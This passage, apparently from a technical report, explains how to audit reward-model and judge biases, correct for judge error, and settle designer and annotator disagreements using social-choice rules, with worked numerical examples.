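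*RewardExplainer* partly makes up for this when it builds training data to correct the reward model. GPT-4o adds a suspected bias to the rejected response, and a second GPT-4o call checks that the chosen response is still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of about 3,000 attempted pairs passed this check and a length limit. The check keeps some bad examples out of the training data, but a reward model trained on examples where precise expressions of uncertainty appear only in rejected responses may still learn to penalize them in general.

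*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns that predict a label, with almost no judgement of whether those patterns are acceptable. A language model writes each candidate pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text, such as "more than half the words overlap". Statistical tests then keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. This cut 625 candidates to 10 in one dataset and 1,695 to 10 in another without anyone reading them. The paper calls a pattern spurious if a label is more or less common among texts with the pattern than overall. By that definition, correct arithmetic would be a spurious cue for good answers to maths problems.

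The next stage is the first to involve a judgement about quality. It tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. One language model edits the pattern out, and another checks that the meaning is unchanged. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" strongly predicted whether a film review was positive, but removing them without changing the sentiment hardly affected the classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier wasn't using these words as shortcuts. In another task, one of the patterns most strongly linked to a label failed the test for reliance in both classifiers they examined.

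They also searched the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench 2, without testing any reward model. In the safety section, the odds that a response was the preferred one were 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. The paper lists this among known reward-model biases, but refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, and the finding doesn't show whether any reward model responds to the apology. Designers can use this kind of search to choose which patterns to test, but not to decide which ones to reject.

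### Biases that judges share with reward models

A search for disagreement between a judge and a reward model can't find biases they share. If both favour padding, padded answers will win more than 50% of the judge's comparisons, and the search will discard padding as a candidate.

Language-model judges and reward models are likely to share biases, because they often learn from similar data. Some preference datasets take their labels from language models. One of these is UltraFeedback, which supplied most of the training data for *RewardExplainer*. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both judges and reward models favoured lists and extra words.

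*RewardExplainer* adds some indirect evidence. It tested three reward models on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of biases in judge models, and they scored between 62.6 and 75.8 out of 100. Training against the suspected biases raised the lowest score from 62.6 to 70.4, while the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 65.1. The strongest reward model gained less than a point. Reward models therefore make mistakes on tests written for judges, but the paper doesn't report whether judge models make the same mistakes on the same items.

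Using a different judge from the one that labelled the reward model's training data should help, and so should using judges from several companies. Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o to make their edits and a model from another family, Qwen3-32B, to check them, because language models tend to favour their own output. But judges from different companies can still all favour polished prose, so designers should test the features they already suspect, such as padding, with human readers, even if no judge flags them.

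Studies of how well model judges agree with people have had mixed results. Ravuru and Srivastava found that Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators weren't experts, and the questions came from a collection on which people often disagree. In an audit of 100 edits that the judge had accepted, 94 had kept the original meaning for the purposes of the task. The judge panel in the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues and GPT-5.4 on legal answers also did fairly well in the comparisons with experts described earlier.

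These figures all describe judgements about texts. They don't measure how often a judge correctly predicts which sensitivities a particular team of designers would accept, so the team has to measure that itself.

### Auditing the judge

Suppose a search finds 200 sensitivities and a judge flags 40 of them as unacceptable. The designers then rule on a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. In that sample, the judge flagged 80% of the sensitivities the designers rejected and passed 90% of those they accepted. Statisticians call these figures the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but "hit rate" and "pass rate" avoid confusion with a reward model's sensitivity to a feature.

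Let U be the number of sensitivities that the designers would reject if they reviewed all 200. The judge should flag 80% of these and 10% of the rest, so

0.8U + 0.1(200 − U) = 40.

This gives 0.7U = 20, so U is about 29. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With N sensitivities, F flags, hit rate h and pass rate s, the formula is

U = [F − (1 − s)N] / (h + s − 1).

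| | Designers would reject | Designers would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 29 | 171 | 200 |

The judge is right about most sensitivities, but 17 of the 40 it flags as unacceptable are actually acceptable. Acceptable sensitivities are so common here that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A team that retrained its reward model to remove everything the judge flagged would spend over 40% of its effort removing influences it wanted to keep.

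The corrected number, U, also depends heavily on the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 95%, U would be 40. If it were 80%, U would be zero, because 20% of 200 acceptable sensitivities would account for all 40 flags. Suppose the designers had estimated the 90% pass rate from a sample in which the judge passed 36 of 40 acceptable sensitivities. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 77% to 96%, so they couldn't rule out that every flag was mistaken.

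The designers would do better to review all 40 flags themselves, plus a random sample of the 160 sensitivities that the judge passed. Unlike the formula, reviewing the flags shows them which 17 are mistaken. The sample shows roughly how many unacceptable sensitivities the judge missed. In a sample of 50, they should expect to find about two of these.

The audit also can't recover sensitivities that the search never proposed. Wang and colleagues tested for such gaps by adding artificial biases to a reward model. Their method was best at suggesting a feature when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. It can reach rarer features through variations, as it did with triple spaces, but it still produced no candidates for 13 of the 20 topics.

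The hit rate and pass rate also apply only to sensitivities like those in the audit. A judge may predict rulings on formatting well and rulings on mental health badly. A larger problem arises if designers measure the pass rate on an ordinary sample and then use the judge to steer a search. The search keeps the candidates that the judge rates lowest, so it collects acceptable features that the judge wrongly rates low along with the real faults. Testing the candidates on new prompts removes chance results, but a consistent bias against claims to objectivity will show up on every new set. The pass rate for these candidates may be far below 90%, so the designers need to measure it on the output of the search.

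The designers' rulings can also be wrong. If they rule after reading a one-line description, the audit measures how well the judge predicts their first impressions. If they and the judge both mistake polish for expertise, the audit will count the shared mistake as a correct verdict. The designers could rule again on a few sensitivities after seeing a trained policy's answers, which would show how many of their first rulings they still agree with.

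## When designers or annotators disagree

Auditing a judge model requires its designers to decide which sensitivities they endorse, but designers on the same team may reach different decisions from the same evidence. Annotators also disagree, and training a reward model on their labels resolves those disagreements by a rule the developers may not know they chose.

### What the dispute is about

One reward model favoured answers about conspiracy theories that suggested seeing a mental health professional. A team could disagree about that suggestion in four ways.

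| Subject of the dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the effect | Do distressed users seek help after reading the sentence, or do they close the app? | An experiment with users |
| Meaning of a criterion | Does "signs of distress" cover a user who can't stop reading about the theory? | A ruling from whoever maintains the guideline |
| Weight of competing values | How many users may the sentence annoy for each one it helps? | Sometimes nothing |
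| Users and contexts covered | Is the assistant for the general public or for patients of a clinic? | Usage data and a decision about whom to serve |

An experiment can settle a factual dispute if both sides accept the measure. Experiments can't establish what a guideline means, but examples can show that two people read it differently. If each designer marks the same 20 messages for signs of distress before discussing them, the team may find that they disagreed about which messages show distress, not about the reward.

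Evidence can end some disputes about values too, because a new fact can change a verdict without changing anyone's values, as with the penalty on web links. Suppose that one in 50 users who ask about conspiracy theories is distressed, and that the sentence helps that user and annoys the other 49. A designer who would annoy up to 100 users to help one accepts the sentence, while a colleague who would annoy only 20 rejects it. If a survey then finds that one in 10 is distressed, the sentence annoys only nine users for each one it helps, and both designers accept it. If the survey finds one in 500, both reject it. They disagree only if the figure is between one in 21 and one in 101, and within that range a more precise survey won't settle the dispute.

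Designers can find out why they disagree by each naming evidence that would change their verdict. If neither can name any, they probably disagree about values or about who the assistant is meant to serve.

### Whose view has authority

When designers disagree, the reward model has no single standard, because their aims define what counts as an error. If the dispute is about a fact, one of them may be wrong, but nobody can show that one designer's aims are the right ones. To settle a dispute about aims, they all need to agree on a procedure before they know its result.

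Annotators supply evidence about quality, so when they disagree, designers may need to understand why more than they need to settle the disagreement. Two annotators who choose different answers may both be right about what suits them, or they may have been careless or had no real preference. Designers can check by showing the same people the same pairs again. If most choose the same answer both times, the split reflects lasting differences.

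When designers and annotators disagree as groups, whose judgment should prevail depends on the question. Annotators who resemble the users have better evidence about whether numbered steps are easy to follow. Designers decide what the assistant is for, so they may refuse to reward flattery that annotators enjoy. Neither group can speak for outsiders whom an answer might harm.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions, offers some help when designers or annotators disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how well the people who give feedback represent everyone the system will affect. They also question whether each person's feedback should count equally, as votes do in an election. A pharmacist's opinion of a dose should clearly count for more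 than a passer-by's, but it is much harder to justify giving some people's opinions more weight on whether warmth matters more than brevity.

### How training settles disputes among annotators

A reward model usually learns from labels without knowing who supplied them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model "hidden context". It includes the annotator's identity and the standard she applied. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a response y is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another response z:

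B(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has made its penalty as small as possible, the scores satisfy

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y).

The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real network has to generalise from limited data, so it may only approximate this ranking.

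Suppose five annotators rank three answers to a how-to question.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | List | Prose | Padded prose |
| 2 | Prose | Padded prose | List |

The list beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, so it wins under majority rule. But prose has the highest Borda count. It gets 40% of the votes against the list and 100% against padded prose, which average to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the list and 0.2 for padded prose. Solving the equation above gives prose a score about 0.30 points higher than the list's. The trained model predicts that prose beats the list 58% of the time and padded prose 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 70%, and the equation requires only that average to be right. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count,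 which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

If the developers had left padded prose out of the data, the list would have led prose by 0.41 points. Including an answer that nobody ranked first changed the sign of the model's sensitivity to lists. Prose and padded prose are "clones" here, since every annotator ranks both of them on the same side of the list. Conitzer and colleagues point out that adding clones can easily change a Borda result, and Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to be common with language models, which write many near-copies of the same answer. A team that finds a penalty on lists should therefore check which answers the lists were compared with before concluding that annotators dislike them.

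Some developers take a majority vote on each pair first and train on the winners. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The list wins two contests and prose wins one, so the list comes first again. This routine step in preparing the data reverses which layout the model scores higher. It also discards the margins, so a vote of three to two counts the same as five to none.

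There is a case for using Borda count here, because none of the five annotators ranks prose last, while two rank the list last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, and report the standard complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose one unit of value by reading about it, while the other 20% each gain 10 units. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five prefer the answer without the information, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 points higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking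 by average benefit from comparisons, however many there are. Designers who want to account for how much people care have to measure it another way, such as by asking low-income students what the information is worth to them.

The researchers also offer a way to detect hidden disagreement. Their reward models give each response a range of possible scores, and a statistic called r² measures how much of the total variation comes from differences between responses rather than the spread within each range. In the dataset they used, annotators had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. A low value can be a sign that the labels mix several standards, but it doesn't show which ones, and careless labelling can lower it too.

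Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting step. Several people rank the responses to each prompt, and the developers combine the rankings using a voting rule they have chosen, then train the reward model on the result. The choice of rule can change the result. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each put a different option first.

### When the votes contradict each other

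Designers who vote on their reasons as well as their verdict can run into another problem. Suppose three designers agree to accept a sensitivity only if the feature tracks quality and its influence is proportionate.

| Designer | Tracks quality? | Proportionate? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each designer is consistent, but the group judges that the sensitivity meets both conditions and still rejects it. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the "doctrinal" or "discursive" paradox. They prove that no procedure for deciding connected questions like these can guarantee consistent group judgements if it allows any consistent set of individual views, treats everyone equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

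The team can vote on each of the two conditions and derive the verdict, which leads it to accept the sensitivity, or vote only on the verdict, which leads it to reject the sensitivity. Voting on the conditions produces reasons that other people can check and apply to later cases, but it imposes a reward that two of the three designers oppose. Voting on the verdict respects their opposition, but the team then can't explain the rejection without contradicting what a majority of its members believe about one of the conditions.

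Voting on the conditions is also more permissive. Any majority that accepts the sensitivity must think it meets both conditions, so a vote on the conditions accepts everything that a vote on the verdict would, and sometimes more. Suppose there is a right answer about whether each condition is met, and each of the three designers independently finds it 80% of the time. If a sensitivity meets both conditions, they would accept it 80% of the time by voting on the conditions and 70% by voting on the verdict. If it fails just one condition, they would wrongly accept it 9% of the time by voting on the conditions and 7% by voting on the verdict.

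The team may not have to choose between the procedures, because evidence can settle whether the feature tracks quality. If the feature does track quality, Cara has no objection left, and she and Ana form a majority for accepting under either procedure. If it doesn't, all three reject. Shrinking the feature's influence until Ben finds it proportionate would also produce a majority for accepting, though Cara would still think the team was rewarding something worthless.

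### Choosing a procedure

A simple majority vote is quick and treats designers as equals. It works well when wrongly endorsing a feature does about as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, but badly when two people who mildly like a feature outvote one who knows it does serious harm.

When designers disagree about how large a sensitivity should be, the team can take the median of their preferred sizes. If three designers would give lists 0, 0.4 and 1.1 points, and each prefers sizes closer to their own, then 0.4 beats any other size in a majority vote. The median also gives designers less reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. She can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Annotators who know how developers will use their labels may have a similar incentive to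 misreport, because people can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

Requiring a supermajority, or giving every designer a veto, protects people who stand to lose a lot. But its effect depends on what happens when the vote fails. One objector can remove a reward if the team needs unanimity to keep it, while one supporter can preserve it if the team needs unanimity to remove it.

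Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a softer kind of veto to write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to choose between responses during training. They asked 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

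consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

Statements needed a consensus score of about 0.723 to be included. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller has 80% support overall, but its consensus score is 0.475, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

The resulting constitution shared about half its concepts with one written by the AI company Anthropic. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the models saw no clear difference in helpfulness and found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless.

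The study shows that public input can produce a working model, but it is weaker evidence about how to resolve disputes, because statements that split the two groups tended to drop out. The researchers also included each principle separately and left conflicts between them to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus formula partly answers this, but it protects a minority only if that minority makes up much of one group, so the statement with 86% support in both groups passes even if everyone else finds it intolerable.

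Discussing a disagreement and then voting again is most useful when people disagree about facts or about what a guideline means, because they can share evidence and discover that they read the guideline differently. If they disagree about values, discussion may not change the votes. Designers should vote privately before the discussion, or everyone may adopt the most senior person's opinion. They should also record which new facts, if any, changed their votes.

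A team can instead give one person the final decision. That person can keep rulings consistent and weigh effects that people who see one answer at a time can't. The risk is that this person's tastes become the standard, so they should publish their reasons and let someone else hear appeals.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that combined public input with internal decisions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each prompt. A language model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the Model Spec itself, because the model had already been trained on human preference data. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy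 theories.

Researchers and a language model turned these gaps into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. They considered risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as whether a permissive rule would enable large-scale manipulation. That is a good reason for reviewers to have the final say. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it focused on preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for later research.

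Designers can settle a dispute without voting by appealing to a governing document such as the Model Spec, and outsiders can check the result. How often this works depends on how clearly the document covers the case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

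Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found that all five answers violated it on 0.7% of requests where the answers were similar, and on 9.7% of requests where they differed most. Varied answers should usually include at least one that complies, so a request on which all of them fail may have exposed a contradiction in the document. The researchers found such contradictions between the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information.

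The judges also disagreed about what the document required, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One parent requested a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge found the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while another called it unreliable because it left out established theories. These judges were language models and the requests were deliberately hard, so the rates don't apply to everyday disputes. The examples still show why a document needs someone to interpret it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts, and a team could use such a process to add its rulings on hard cases.

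A sampled jury lets developers choose explicitly whose judgments count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them. Its predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

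Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and the researchers analysed 16 of these. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data, and they changed 14% of classifications. This is evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new classifications were better. People who disagree about a classification can also disagree about who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so a team would know if the decision depended on a single juror. When deciding whether to penalise lists, designers could reserve seats for people who use the instructions while doing a repair. They should also ask some of these people directly, since the system can predict their votes wrongly.

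Using different rewards for different contexts or users avoids forcing one answer on everyone. A reward model could favour lists in repair guides but not in essays, or users could choose the layout themselves. This works when people disagree because their needs differ, but not when the dispute concerns harm to others, and it may not help users who would choose flattery that misleads them. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily and may conflict with one another. Each extra reward also needs its own data and tests.

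### What to do while the dispute is open

Developers often need a default before the disagreement is resolved. They can keep the disputed feature's influence on the reward, shrink it, remove it, or limit optimization against the reward model, but each option favours somebody in the dispute.

Suppose the suggestion to see a professional adds 2.46 points to the reward, the lowest estimate given earlier, and the starting model includes it in 10% of answers about conspiracy theories. If the suggestion has no other effect on the reward, the optimal policies are as follows.

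| Default | Strength of KL penalty, β | Answers with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the influence | 1 | 57% |
| Halve the influence | 1 | 28% |
| Remove the influence | 1 | 10% |
| Keep the influence but optimize less | 2 | 28% |

Keeping the influence would still change the model's behaviour, because users would see the suggestion nearly six times as often as before. Removing it would preserve the starting model's habit, which perhaps no designer chose either. Removal would also take away any help the reward gave to distressed users, and the correction may damage the reward model's other judgements.

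If one designer wants the suggestion only for distressed users and another never wants it, halving its reward everywhere as a compromise satisfies neither of them. Optimizing less produces the same 28%, but it also halves the effect of every other reward, including the reward for correctness, so users get worse answers to questions unrelated to the dispute.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a more cautious default, which scores each response near the bottom of its range of possible scores. They trained reward models on the mixed data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then evaluated them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of prompts, and the most successful cautious model did so on 13.4%. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard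 model. Most designers would accept that loss of accuracy when the danger is a harmful answer. In a dispute about lists, the same method would score responses with lists according to the preferences of the people who dislike lists most.

A team should decide whether to keep a disputed reward while it collects evidence by considering which mistake would do more damage and which is easier to undo. An unnecessary list wastes a little time, so the team can keep a reward for lists in the meantime. If the dispute is about whether a reward encourages invented quotations, the team should remove the reward before investigating, because users may act on a false quotation before anyone corrects it.

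People who prefer the default have less reason to help settle the dispute. The team can reduce this problem by setting a date on which the default expires, agreeing on what evidence to collect before then, and naming someone to make the decision if the evidence doesn't settle the dispute.
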